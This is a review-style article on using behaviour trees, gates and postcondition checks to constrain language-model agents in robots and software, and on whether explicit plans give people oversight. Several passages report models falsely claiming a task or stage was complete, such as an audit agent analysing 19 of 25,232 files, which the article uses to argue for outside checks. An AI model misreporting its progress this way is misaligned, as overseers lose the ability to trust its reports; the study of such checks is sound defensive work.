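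The acquire stage tests the model's judgement better. With the full menu, the model always picked the right skill but chose the wrong object in 30 of the 120 cases. With the shorter menu, it picked the wrong skill seven times, always when the arm should have reset after a failed grasp. The 120 cases repeat a small number of typed descriptions, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 independent cases would be.

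The right-hand column shows that a short menu is not enough. When choosing from the menu token by token, the same model picked `DIRECT_GRASP` every time an object needed the oriented grasp, and it did not finish any episodes.

The order of the candidates in the prompt also matters. Wake and Wagle reran the acquire decisions with seven fixed orders. The stage-limited menu gave between 90 and 113 correct decisions, and the full menu between 14 and 90. The stage-limited menu did better under every order, but the headline figures of 113 and 90 are each the best of their seven. Changing the order changed the model's choice in 46 of the 120 cases with the stage-limited menu and in all 120 with the full menu. They tested complete episodes only with the original order.

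The effect in this comparison does not require a behaviour tree. Wake and Wagle point out that hiding the invalid choices in the full menu would achieve it, so a state machine or a single variable holding the current stage could too. The tree is a convenient place to keep the menus because the developer has already divided the task into stages there.

### Who decides that a step is done

The model also filled in a field saying whether the stage was complete, which the tree ignored. To see what would happen if it didn't, Wake and Wagle saved the model's scores at 15 moments in a block-stacking task and replayed them under different rules. Since the scores never changed, any difference came from the rules:

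- With stage-limited choices and an outside check of the postcondition, there were no errors.
- With choices from every stage on offer, the model chose `DONE` too early at 10 of the 15 moments.
- With the model's own completion field in charge, the task ended too early at the same 10 moments.

The 15 moments came from five runs and covered grasping, placing and completion, so those 10 appear to be all the moments when the stack was unfinished. The model reported completion whether or not the work was done, so its report can't be used to tell whether the task is finished. In a larger set of 120 manipulation episodes, it asked to finish eight times, and the outside check blocked seven of those requests because the task was not done.

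In complete stacking runs, the model finished all ten with the behaviour tree and none without it. The runs without the tree contained 60 out-of-order actions.

Smyth and colleagues found false reports from much larger models too, so the case for an outside check is not limited to small models. But the check needs reliable information. Wake and Wagle's postconditions read the simulator's internal state, which records exactly where each block is. A real robot has to work out the blocks' positions from its cameras and touch sensors.

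In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) tested a robot agent on the same 39 household tasks in a text version, where the records are always right, and in a simulator, where a vision model interprets camera images and movement can fail. Of 293 runs that succeeded in text, 168 succeeded in the simulator. In one task, two of the robot's skills gave conflicting results about whether a wallet was visible in the same image, and the robot kept failing to photograph it.

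### Failures that the tree did not prevent

In Wake and Wagle's navigation test, a simulated robot had to visit five kitchen fixtures in order. It completed 1 of 10 runs with the tree and none without it. The tree eliminated the 26 or 27 out-of-order actions that the robot took without it, but in the other nine runs the route planner failed on the way to the first fixture. The tree detected that the robot had not arrived but had no good way to get it there.

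They then added a recovery branch and deliberately made the planner fail. The model chose the recovery action, replanning the route, in all ten runs. One run got past the first fixture and went on to visit all five. On the manipulation tasks, the system completed 102 of 120 episodes. The 18 failures came from physical skills, such as failing to open a door after repeated attempts.

The model was also unreliable at telling whether any of its choices was valid. Wake and Wagle tested this on 60 cases, half of them with no valid candidate. With an `ABSTAIN` option on the menu, the model rejected 28 of the 30 cases that had no valid candidate, but chose the right value in only 17 of the other 30. It got 45 of the 60 right with the scored menu and 51 when it wrote its answer freely.

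In a behaviour tree, the model's leaf can return failure when the model abstains, and a fallback can then ask the user. At these rates, the questions would be a nuisance, because most decisions in ordinary use have a valid answer. Raising the score needed to act might not help, as Wake and Wagle conclude that the scores are not reliable measures of confidence. Where code can tell that no candidate is valid, such as when no object is in view, a condition that checks for this before the model's leaf is safer than an option to abstain inside it.

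Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model, performed better overall but also did worse with the full menu. It made 120 of 120 decisions correctly and completed 8 of 10 episodes with the stage-limited menu, compared with 90 of 120 decisions and no episodes with the full one. Wake and Wagle did not repeat the abstain test with this model.

### Software agents with the same structure

Behaviour trees have reached software agents mostly through developers' own tools. Jido, an agent framework for the Elixir programming language, has a behaviour-tree package with a blackboard and a waiting status in addition to the usual three statuses. flying-dice's *abtree* (2026) runs coding agents such as Claude and Codex through workflows that the developer writes as trees. *Behaviour trees for autonomous agents* (maxthelion, 2026) calls behaviour trees a favourite way to get language-model agents to work on software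 projects. None of these examples is evidence about reliability. Wake and Wagle's system completed all 12 runs on a Windows computer, but they covered only three short tasks: starting a timer, saving a text and moving to a folder.

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a more informative test of the same principles, though it doesn't use a behaviour tree. Its agents searched a program for a hidden flaw that let users bypass the login. The harness splits the audit into stages and starts a separate agent for each, with only that stage's instructions and tools. At the end of a stage, code checks the files on disk. If anything is missing, the agent gets a list of the missing items and tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the whole run stops.

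They compared StateGate with one long prompt and with two versions of a workflow graph. The stricter graph had gates between stages but relied on the agent to report whether the work within a stage was complete. That agent produced 25,232 files of readable source code and analysed 19 of them. StateGate's agent produced 178, analysed them all and was the only one to find the flaw. One task can't show how often the method works, but it does show why a postcondition has to test the step that matters. Here that step was reading the files, although producing them was easy to check and the agent did it thoroughly.

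Their generator also tests the gates by tampering with simulated files and confirming that each gate reports an error. This catches gates that would pass anything.

Huang and colleagues derive a probability of $(1-\delta)^m$ that a run completes every required stage, where $\delta$ is the chance that a single check fails and $m$ is the number of required transitions. If the checks are perfect, this probability is 1 regardless of prompt length. But an agent can run out of attempts before finishing, even if every check works, so the argument shows only that the agent cannot skip a stage.

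### Larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated Wake and Wagle's comparison on a current frontier model. The closest test is in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), which uses a state machine instead of a tree. A simulated user directs an agent through a purchasing project over 44 turns, asking for steps out of order, cancelling one, and mentioning finished steps again without wanting them redone. An episode succeeds only if the agent does every requested step once, repeats a step only when the user orders it, and does nothing else.

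The state machine is outside the model and marks a step as done only when it receives a valid receipt. The researchers varied how much influence the state machine had. The table gives success rates on ten-step projects, with 128 episodes per cell.

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
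| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, and a gate that refuses violations | 98% | 95% | 98% |

When the models did not reason, showing them an accurate record helped much less than having code act on it. Letting the larger model reason before each turn closed most of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 episodes from the conversation alone when it could reason and the instructions stated that each step happens once. When the instructions omitted that rule, it succeeded in 16. So the structure helps partly by supplying a rule that the user forgot to state, and a better model still needs that rule.

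The gate depends on another model call to work out which step the user means. A behaviour tree that sends free-text requests to its branches has the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues had a model reword the requests, this call still matched the intended step about 98% of the time, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%, because one wrong match can make a 44-turn episode fail.

The gate hurt performance on a benchmark in which the agent has to notice a cue in ordinary text. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with the conversation alone and 55% with a gate that enforced the other call's judgement, because most of the choices the gate refused were correct. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the gate raised the larger Qwen model's score from 39% to 54% but made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely broke the airline's rules.

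*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also puts coded gates in front of tool calls. It includes a frontier model, but with a sample of only five. All 161 refusals by its most active gate were correct, though the researchers wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on. After a gate blocked a bad call, the agent did not always find a good one.

Hübel and colleagues reverse the arrangement by letting the model choose the next skill freely. Each skill is a small fixed tree whose guards the model cannot change. Across 161 text tasks, their system beat the strongest simpler agent by 10 percentage points with a model of four billion parameters and by 5 points with nine billion, and tied with it at 27 billion. All the agents used the same skills and checks, so the gains came from how the system presented calls and errors to the model and are little evidence of what the guards add.

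The guards' main advantage is that they can stop the robot quickly, however capable the model is. On a real four-legged robot running a nine-billion-parameter model on board, the system completed 11 of 15 trials. When an operator or a guard interrupted a movement, the system sent the stop command after a median of 19 milliseconds. The model took more than three seconds to choose its next action after an interruption or a timeout.

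People still have to write these trees and skills, which takes time. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, a behaviour in which a robot pulls a door open and walks through it first succeeded after about 11 hours of authoring over five days.

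## Language models that write behaviour trees

Writing a behaviour tree by hand takes skill, so several teams now have a language model write the whole tree from a request. A program checks the tree before it runs. The model in these systems has usually finished its work before the first tick, whereas Wake and Wagle's model made a choice at every stage of the task.

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) describes a system that writes behaviour trees for people who know what they want done but nothing about the robot's software. Usually a developer who knows the robot's skills has to list them in the prompt, but in this system the robot publishes the list itself.

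### From a request to a running tree

The robot runs a server that offers the agent five operations through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Four of them return information:

- the robot's skills, with the type of each parameter and the conditions under which the skill succeeds, fails or keeps running
- the permitted inner nodes, such as sequence, fallback and parallel
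- optional templates for common patterns, which the researchers call rootstocks
- the names of objects, rooms and locations, without saying which object is where

The fifth operation submits a finished tree. The agent cannot change the code of a skill.

One of the simulated tasks is the bread errand: "Search pantry, then fridge for bread. If found, pick it up." The coding agent Claude Code starts afresh for each task, fetches the lists and writes a tree. In outline, a reasonable answer would be:

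```
Fallback: find the bread
  Sequence: pantry
    navigate(pantry)
    detect(bread)
    pick(bread)
  Sequence: fridge
    navigate(fridge)
    open(fridge)
    detect(bread)
    pick(bread)
```

The gate, a piece of ordinary code on the robot, then checks that the text parses as a tree, that every inner node is of a permitted type, that every leaf is a listed skill, and that every parameter is present and has the right type. If a check fails, the agent receives the specific error, such as the name of a skill that does not exist, and can try again up to five times. Once a tree passes, the robot's software builds and runs it.

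The gate never simulates the tree, so it accepts some trees that cannot work. In PyTrees, the library that runs these trees in simulation, a fallback can be written with or without memory, and both versions are valid. Without memory, the tree above starts again from the pantry at every tick, so a robot on its way to the fridge turns back and never arrives. With memory, the robot completes the errand.

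### The simulated tasks

Salfity and colleagues tested 110 tasks in the simulator PyRoboSim. The 60 core tasks cover five types, from picking up an object in a known place to searching two places and delivering what the robot finds. The other 50 vary the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma4 31B, a smaller open model that runs on a local workstation, attempted each task once with templates and once without. The simulator compared the final state of the world with the state the task required.

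| Of 110 tasks | Valid at first attempt | Succeeded | Never valid | Failed while running | Ran, but missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no templates | 108 | 101 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Sonnet, templates | 110 | 106 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma, no templates | 97 | 55 | 5 | 37 | 13 |
| Gemma, templates | 99 | 91 | 9 | 8 | 2 |

Without templates, 105 of Gemma's trees eventually passed the validity check, but 50 of them still failed. Many of these failures came from bad logic, such as trying to grasp an object while already holding another. Sonnet's valid trees rarely failed, so passing the check was a much better predictor of success for Sonnet's trees than for Gemma's.

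Templates raised Gemma's success on the core tasks from 50% to 83%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that need a fallback. Gemma's successes rose from 4 out of 12 to 10 on tasks like the bread errand, and from none to 7 on tasks that involve searching for an object and then placing it. Gemma already succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without templates when fetching an object from a known place.

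The three templates in the published example cover picking up an object after detecting it, searching several places for an object, and searching for an object and then delivering it. These are close to the task types in the test, so the gain shows how much templates help when their author has anticipated the tasks. The templates may also have hindered the smaller model slightly, since the number of tasks on which Gemma never produced a valid tree rose from 5 to 9.

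### Fourteen tasks on a physical robot

The team then connected the same agent to a Husarion Panther, a wheeled robot that came with ready-made navigation software and used a different tree library, with trees in XML instead of JSON. The 14 tasks ranged from driving to the kitchen entrance to patrolling a hallway and facing each person the robot met. Every tree passed the gate, three of them only after a retry.

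The researchers judged success by watching the robot, and they tested every branch of each tree. For a task with a recovery plan, they blocked the robot's way to the elevator three times and checked that it returned to the lab entrance. They took off half a point when a tree departed slightly from the request, for example by making the robot spin continuously when the user had asked it to pan back and forth.

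Without templates, Sonnet scored 14 out of 14 and Gemma 13.5, and both did slightly worse with them. Salfity and colleagues think these templates suited the robot's skills less well. Templates may also have been less useful because one of the skills already waits for a detection, which would take several nodes on a simulated robot.

Sonnet took 50 to 70 seconds per tree, and Gemma took 130 to 140. In preliminary tests, an agent that had already fetched the lists took 5 to 10 seconds.

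### Requests the robot cannot carry out

Ten further requests needed abilities the robot lacked, such as speaking, following a person continuously, counting objects or calling an elevator, so the right response was to decline. With templates available, Sonnet declined 7 and Gemma declined 5 in the simulator, and each declined 7 on the physical robot.

In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For example, when asked to call the elevator, the agent wrote a tree that made the robot drive to the elevator and wait. Gemma once wrote a tree that referred to a television and other things missing from the robot's list of names. When asked to ask a person's name, every agent dropped its role and answered as if in conversation. Salfity and colleagues count that as a failure to decline, although the answer does not move the robot.

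The gate cannot catch the elevator tree because the request is not one of its inputs. If $L$ is the request, $C$ the robot's published lists and $\mathcal{T}$ the tree, the two steps are

$$\mathcal{T} = S(L, C), \qquad g(\mathcal{T}, C) \in \{\text{run}, \text{reject}\}$$

where $S$ is the agent and $g$ the gate. Now compare "go to the elevator and wait" with "call the elevator". If the agent writes the same tree for both, $g$ receives the same inputs and has to return the same answer. It should accept the tree for the first request, so it will accept it for the second. Better checks on skills and parameters cannot change this.

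A checker that also receives $L$ could tell the two apart, but it would have to interpret ordinary language, which in practice means another model call. Salfity and colleagues suggest that such requests may need checks on intent. A prompt in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) shows one possible form of such a check. The model first works out the goal, and may keep an outcome only if it can explain, step by step, how the available skills would bring it about. This is the right thing to check, but the check still relies on a model's judgement.

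Narrowing the robot's abilities may help a little. Salfity and colleagues believe that the Panther, which cannot pick things up, left the agents fewer skills to improvise with. However, only Gemma declined more requests with the Panther, and the difference was two requests. The planner in *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026) did better on a different test, recognising all three impossible tasks after five steps on average. It worked step by step with feedback from its tools, which may have made the missing ability easier to notice, but three tasks is a very small sample.

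A server could also offer a "none of these" operation, as a schema can, so that the robot's software can record the missing ability and report it to the user.

### Checking what the tree will do

The 37 trees of Gemma's that failed while running are a more promising target, because code can find many such faults without knowing the request. A model checker is a program that explores every situation a system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, describe one for behaviour trees. The user supplies the tree, a description of how the world responds, and the properties. For a robot with one gripper, a property might be

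$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{pick} \rightarrow \text{hand empty})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment". The tool either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run of ticks that ends in a violation.

BehaVerify treats each tick as one step, assuming that the world changes only between ticks. If each visit to a node were a separate step, a tree with 100 nodes could need more than 100 steps per tick. The team rebuilt a drone controller that another tool's developers had used as an example, and when they checked it, they found a violation of its battery-priority rule that nobody had reported.

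This would catch the grasping error, and also the endless walk between pantry and fridge if the user stated that the errand must end. But someone has to describe each skill's effects, as with PDDL. General properties of this kind would not catch the elevator tree, which breaks no rule about grippers or batteries.

All of these checks assume that each leaf is a skill that works as its name describes. That assumption weakens when the agent also writes the skills. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, write two behaviours for the humanoid robot Pepper, one for greeting visitors and one for guarding a place. The agent wrote a short script that becomes a behaviour tree, and the Python code for the tree's leaves.

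Both behaviours worked on the first attempt, but much of their logic ended up in the Python code. The researchers counted 40 logical elements, such as conditions and priorities, in the scripts and 41 in the Python. After an expert added written guidelines to the prompt, there were 76 in the scripts and 19 in the Python. Either version would pass a gate that checks the names of leaves. If an agent may write its own skills, somebody has to review the code of those skills as well as the tree.

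### Small models trained to write trees

Small models can run on the robot itself, without a network connection. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained to turn a task description and a list of actions into an XML behaviour tree. GPT-4o-mini wrote variations on 570 trees from open-source robotics projects, which gave 5,204 training examples.

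A parser rejects any tree that is malformed or uses an unlisted action, and the model tries again. If a leaf fails while the robot is carrying out the task, and the tree's own fallbacks and retries do not recover, the model rewrites that part of the tree. The new part has to pass the parser before it replaces the old one. The tree can therefore change during a task, so a person who approved the first version may not have approved the changes.

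The test had 52 navigation and manipulation tasks in a simulator. A tree succeeded if it ran and reached the goal.

| Tasks solved, of 52 | No example in the prompt | One example |
|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 | 44 | 48 |
| BTGenBot-2 with both checks | 47 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with both checks | 40 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 37 | 44 |

Giving the large models one example helped them more than the checks did, so they probably trailed partly because the format was unfamiliar. Even with an example, they still trailed on the 16 hardest tasks, where BTGenBot-2 solved 14, GPT-5 Thinking 9 and Opus 4.1 8. Both large models date from 2025, and their successors may have closed the gap. On physical robots, BTGenBot-2 solved 17 of the 18 easy tasks without the checks and all 18 with them.

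In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model that also receives a picture of the scene, and ran its trees on two kinds of robot arm. Their format forbids an inner node from having a child of its own type, such as a sequence directly inside a sequence. This rule keeps the model from producing endless nested copies, and it restricts designers little because they can usually merge such a pair into one node.

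The same problem arises when a command is meant for a whole swarm of simple robots. A typical command is to find a target, approach it and turn red. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), one program translates the spoken or typed command into English, a safety classifier rejects dangerous commands, a language model writes the behaviour tree, and a parser accepts the tree only if every node is on a fixed list.

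With no example in the prompt, the parser accepted none of the trees written by Falcon3, a 10-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on 2,063 synthetic examples, 72% of the model's trees were accepted. With two examples in the prompt, the parser accepted 94% of the trees from the original model and 98% from the fine-tuned one, so prompt examples helped more than fine-tuning. Each percentage is based on 50 commands, and the tests did not measure whether the robots completed their tasks.

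The classifier checks the command and the parser checks the tree, but neither checks that the tree matches the command. A harmless command can therefore produce a tree for a different task without either one rejecting it. The classifier is also meant to reject commands outside the swarm's domain, which might stop some impossible requests, but Majeed and Majid did not test it separately.

By contrast, only the system prompt restricts the planner in *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) to a list of permitted nodes. CommandSwarm's parser still rejected some trees after training, which is a reason to add a gate that checks the planner's output.

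Constrained decoding could prevent models from writing trees that the parser would reject. *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026) tested this with small models that had to clear objects from a table in a safe order under invented physical laws. The models learned these laws from a synthetic text of about 342,000 tokens. Enforcing the full grammar at every step produced trees that compiled but encoded the wrong plan. Forcing only the opening XML tag worked better.

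None of the checks on the tree's form caught actions in the wrong order. In one scene, a disc lay on top of a cube, and the tree made the robot start with an unrelated cylinder. An operator pointed out the mistake, and the model rewrote the tree correctly. Sathi and Tiwari report that one correction was enough in every case they tried, but they do not say how many they tried. The method also needs an operator who notices the wrong order.

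### Search and planning with a model's help

Instead of writing one tree, a program can build many and keep the best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Tree Generation with LLM-MCTS-BT as a Pre-Planner Bridging Priors and Uncertainty*, start from a plain sequence. The model suggests edits, such as adding a fallback or a condition, and rates each resulting tree from −2 to 2 on seven qualities, including safety and correctness. To decide which tree $v'$ to develop next from its parent $v$, the program picks the highest value of

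$$\frac{Q(v')}{N(v')} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(v)}{N(v')}}$$

where $Q$ is the total rating so far, $N$ the number of visits and $c$ a constant. The first term favours trees with good ratings, and the second favours those that the program has rarely tried.

On 40 household tasks in a text simulator, this method completed 33 when the model knew where everything was and 30 when it did not. The best alternative completed 28 and 26, even though its prompt included an expert's solution. The search relies on the model's ratings and never runs a tree. The researchers' separate approval scores and rankings also came from language models, so the completion rate is the most reliable measure.

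An older design gives the model less authority. In Cai, Chen and colleagues' *HBTP* (2024), a symbolic planner builds the tree backwards from the goal, much as backchaining does. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$ and facts that it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$. If condition $c$ has to hold after $a$, then before it the robot needs

$$c_a = \text{pre}(a) \cup (c \setminus \text{add}(a))$$

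To satisfy the condition "holding bread", the robot can pick the bread up from the fridge. This gives the planner a new condition: the robot is at the fridge, the door is open, the bread is inside and the hand is empty. The planner adds a branch that picks up the bread whenever this condition holds, then repeats the process until it finds a condition that is true at the start.

The language model predicts which actions the solution will use, and the planner tries those first. A wrong prediction slows the search but does not make the tree incorrect. The second use of the model is riskier because the planner also discards every action involving objects or verbs the model did not identify as relevant. If the model omits a needed object, such as the fridge, the planner may be unable to find a solution. The program then prompts the model again with the longest partial plans and the discarded items.

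In the largest scenario, with 7,338 possible actions, the planner found a tree for 53% of tasks on the first attempt and 83% after up to three rounds of feedback. It took about 0.03 seconds per tree, while the same kind of planner without a model took more than an hour. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and the percentages measure only whether the planner found a tree.

Cai and colleagues gain speed by giving up part of a planner's ability to prove that a request is impossible, since a failed search may only mean that the model left something out. Even a full search needs the right goal. No skill can achieve "elevator called", so a planner given that goal would correctly report failure to the user. But if the model translates the request as "robot at elevator", the planner produces a correct tree for the wrong goal.

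*CABTO* (2026) has the model write the preconditions and effects of the skills as well, which saves an expert's time. The planner's guarantee then depends on the model's descriptions, and the system tests the effects of actions during execution.

### Five meanings of success

The best scores from these systems look more alike than they are:

| | Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
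| Salfity and colleagues | 110 simulated tasks | The world ends in the required state | 96% |
| Izzo and colleagues | 52 simulated tasks | The tree runs and reaches the goal | 98% |
| Majeed and Majid | 50 commands | The parser accepts the tree | 98% |
| Wang and colleagues, LLM-MCTS-BT | 40 household tasks | The agent completes the task in a text simulator | 82.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Four sets of 50 tasks | The planner finds a tree | 83% to 99%, depending on the set |

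Without templates, Gemma's score on the 110 simulated tasks depends heavily on how success is measured. The gate accepted its first attempt on 88% of the tasks, but its success rate was 50% when judged by what the robot did.

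## Readable, auditable, controllable: what an explicit plan gives people

When a behaviour tree passes every automatic check and still does the wrong thing, a person has to catch the mistake. Developers often say explicit plans make this possible because they are "transparent" or "interpretable", words that cover three different properties.

A plan is readable if someone who sees it can predict what the agent will do in a given situation. To test this, a researcher could show people the bread tree, tell them that the pantry is empty and the fridge is closed, and ask what the robot will do next.

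An agent is auditable if a record shows what the rules allowed, what the agent chose and what happened, and that record matches what actually ran. To test this, a researcher could give auditors the records of a hundred payments, five of them forbidden, and count how many of the five they find.

An agent is controllable if a person can stop, change or forbid a step and get the effect they expected. Researchers can test this by having people edit a plan, predict what the edit will do, and then run the edited plan.

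An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two:

- **Readable only.** A manufacturer prints the bread tree on the robot's box, but the robot keeps no log and has no stop button. The owner knows that it will search the pantry first. If a jar breaks there, the owner can't find out how it happened or prevent it next time.
- **Auditable only.** A payment agent chooses its own steps and finishes within a second, while the bank records every call, the limit in force and the new balance. An auditor can reconstruct the whole run the next day, but nobody could have predicted it or stepped in.
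- **Controllable only.** A robot runs on one neural network that turns camera images into movements, and it stores nothing. Its operator can press a stop button or lock the kitchen door, but can't predict what the robot will do or find out later what it did.

### From an explicit plan to oversight

The argument that explicit plans give people oversight has several steps:

1. The plan that people see is the plan that runs.
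2. People who read the plan can tell what the agent will do.
3. People who can tell what the agent will do notice when it is wrong.
4. People who notice a mistake can correct the plan, and the correction works as they expect.
5. So an explicit plan lets people prevent the agent's mistakes.

The conclusion follows if people have time to read the plan before it runs, but all four premises can fail.

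The harness determines whether the agent follows the plan that people can see. An engine that executes a behaviour tree runs the plan as written, but a model may be free to ignore a to-do list. The plan can also change after a person has approved it, as when BTGenBot-2 rewrites a failed branch during a task. A harness can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved plan and refusing to run any other version, but then the robot has to stop and ask for approval before every repair.

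Reading a plan may reveal little if the important decisions happen inside its leaves. In the bill errand, a reader can predict that the tree will halve whatever total the model finds, but not what that total will be. A tree with a single leaf called `HANDLE the request`, run by a language model, would be just as explicit, but a reader could predict almost nothing from it. Leaves that run ordinary code can also hide decisions. In the first behaviours Claude Code wrote for the robot Pepper, about half the logic was in the Python code behind the leaves.

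Size is another obstacle. A person can read the bread tree in a minute, but the trees that run commercial robots can have thousands of nodes, and some links between them do not appear in the drawing.

### Links that the tree does not show

Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues (2023), in *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, studied implicit dependencies between nodes in the software of Magazino, a German company whose robots pick items from warehouse shelves. One node may compute a position that a node in a distant branch needs, or switch on a sensor that another node uses. The designer has to make sure that the node the other depends on always runs first, because the tree's structure doesn't enforce this.

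The bread errand can show how such a fault arises. Suppose `LOOK` writes the bread's position to the blackboard and `PICK UP` reads it. A developer wants to save time when the user has already said where the bread is:

```
Sequence: pantry
  Fallback: bread located
    user says it is here?
    LOOK in pantry         (writes position)
  PICK UP bread            (reads position)
```

This sensible-looking tree fails if the user has said that the bread is in the pantry. The fallback then succeeds at its first child, so `LOOK` never runs and `PICK UP` has no position to reach for.

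In Magazino's trees, bugs of this kind can go unnoticed for days or weeks after deployment, because they are often in branches that rarely run. When one appears, the robot has to stop working.

Köckemann and colleagues find such faults by using a planner in reverse. They describe the tree's own rules as planning actions, such as "if a child of a sequence succeeds, start the next child", and give the planner the fault as its goal. For a node $n$ that needs data $x$, the goal is

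$$\text{available}(x) = \text{false}, \qquad \text{state}(n) = \text{running}$$

If the planner finds a plan, the plan is a list of events that a developer can follow to the fault. In the example, the events would be `user says it is here?` succeeding and `PICK UP` starting. If the planner exhausts the possibilities without finding a plan, the link is safe.

Each test concerns one piece of data and one node that needs it. Before the search, the program substitutes a single stand-in node for each branch that contains neither that node nor any node that produces the data. This shrinks the problem so much that almost all tests on random trees finished in well under a second, including tests on trees with more than 3,000 nodes. On Magazino's production trees, the method found only minor problems, as the researchers expected, since several hundred robots were already using those trees every day.

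The test assumes that each leaf can succeed or fail freely, so it may report sequences of events that never occur in practice. It also checks only that the data exists, so a language-model leaf that writes the wrong total to the blackboard still passes.

Hidden links make a tree harder to control as well as harder to read. Deleting the pantry branch from the original bread tree also disables the fridge search. A developer could run this kind of test after every edit and show the editor the resulting sequence of events before the new tree goes live.

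### Whether people notice a flawed plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) measured how well people judge an agent's plans. Their results cover 248 people recruited online, who used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six simulated tasks, including repaying a credit card, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed.

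The researchers split the participants into four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action as it came up, a third could do both, and the fourth could only watch. Everyone then said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. A participant scored 1 for trusting a correct plan or distrusting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Half of the plans were correct, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 0.50. The participants came close to doing that. Among those who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one.

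One of the flawed plans was for a user who wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it skipped one. None of the participants who had to accept the plan got a correct result. In the two groups that could edit it, 10% and 13% got a correct result, although the tutorial had covered the format of plans. In the group that could only watch, about half still trusted the outcome after the assistant had carried out the task wrongly.

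Editing also lowered the researchers' average rating of the plans, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 3.8 to 3.6 in one editing group and to 3.7 in the other. Participants slightly improved the currency plan but worsened all three plans that were already correct. In the alarm task, 95% and 89% of runs were correct in the two groups that left the plan alone, against 75% and 82% in the two that could edit it.

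Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but while carrying it out the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, so people could not have caught the mistake by reading the plan. With step-by-step approval, 23% and 22% of runs were correct, compared with 6% and 3% without it. More than three quarters of the people who could have stopped the wrong itinerary still did not.

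Across all six tasks, the share of correct results ranged from 47% to 56%, and no form of involvement consistently raised it. People who took part in planning or execution reported a heavier mental load.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would write fewer flawed plans. The finding about readers may still hold, though, since people who see fewer mistakes have less reason to look for them. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people considered risky, and all three correct ones were for the safer tasks, so the study can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk. The participants also had little at stake, as they earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result.

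Some of these flaws can be prevented without a human reader. Each step in PlanCompiler's format names a single operation, so a plan cannot combine two transactions in one step, although a model could still leave one out. Human review is more useful for what code can't check, such as whether the user wanted to sell those dollars.

### Rules that the user confirms

Another approach is to have people confirm rules, which are shorter than plans, and leave the checking to code. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, built a planning assistant that works this way. One of its test scenarios is a puzzle in which a counsellor must escort three relatives to another room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. The system uses GPT-4 and goes through these steps:

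1. The user describes the task, and the model writes a plan.
2. The model extracts the rules from the description, translates them into logical formulas and translates those back into English.
3. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for a new version of the others.
4. The user sets a slider for each rule to say how strictly it applies.
5. The model translates the plan into the language of a model checker, which lists every rule that the plan breaks.
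6. The planner tries again, with up to three attempts in all.

Twelve people, recruited through university mailing lists, each worked on two scenarios. In each scenario they used four versions of the system: the full one, one without sliders, one without the rule translator, and GPT-4 alone. They rated the full version significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Without the translator, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they could not correct it.

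These results are people's opinions of the system. The study did not report how many of the final plans were correct, and its sample of twelve volunteers, with an average age of 25, was small and narrow. The volunteers valued confirming the rules, which is a reason to expect that people would do it.

The user confirms an English sentence, however, while the model checker tests a formula. One of the team's published examples is the rule that a robot keeps cleaning until it has finished or its battery is dead. The formula given for it is

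$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{cleaning}\ \mathbf{U}\ (\text{complete} \lor \neg\,\text{battery dead})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ again means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". The stray $\neg$, which means "not", changes the rule to "until it has finished or its battery is *not* dead". With a charged battery that condition is already true, so a robot that never starts cleaning obeys the rule. A user who reads the English version would tick it.

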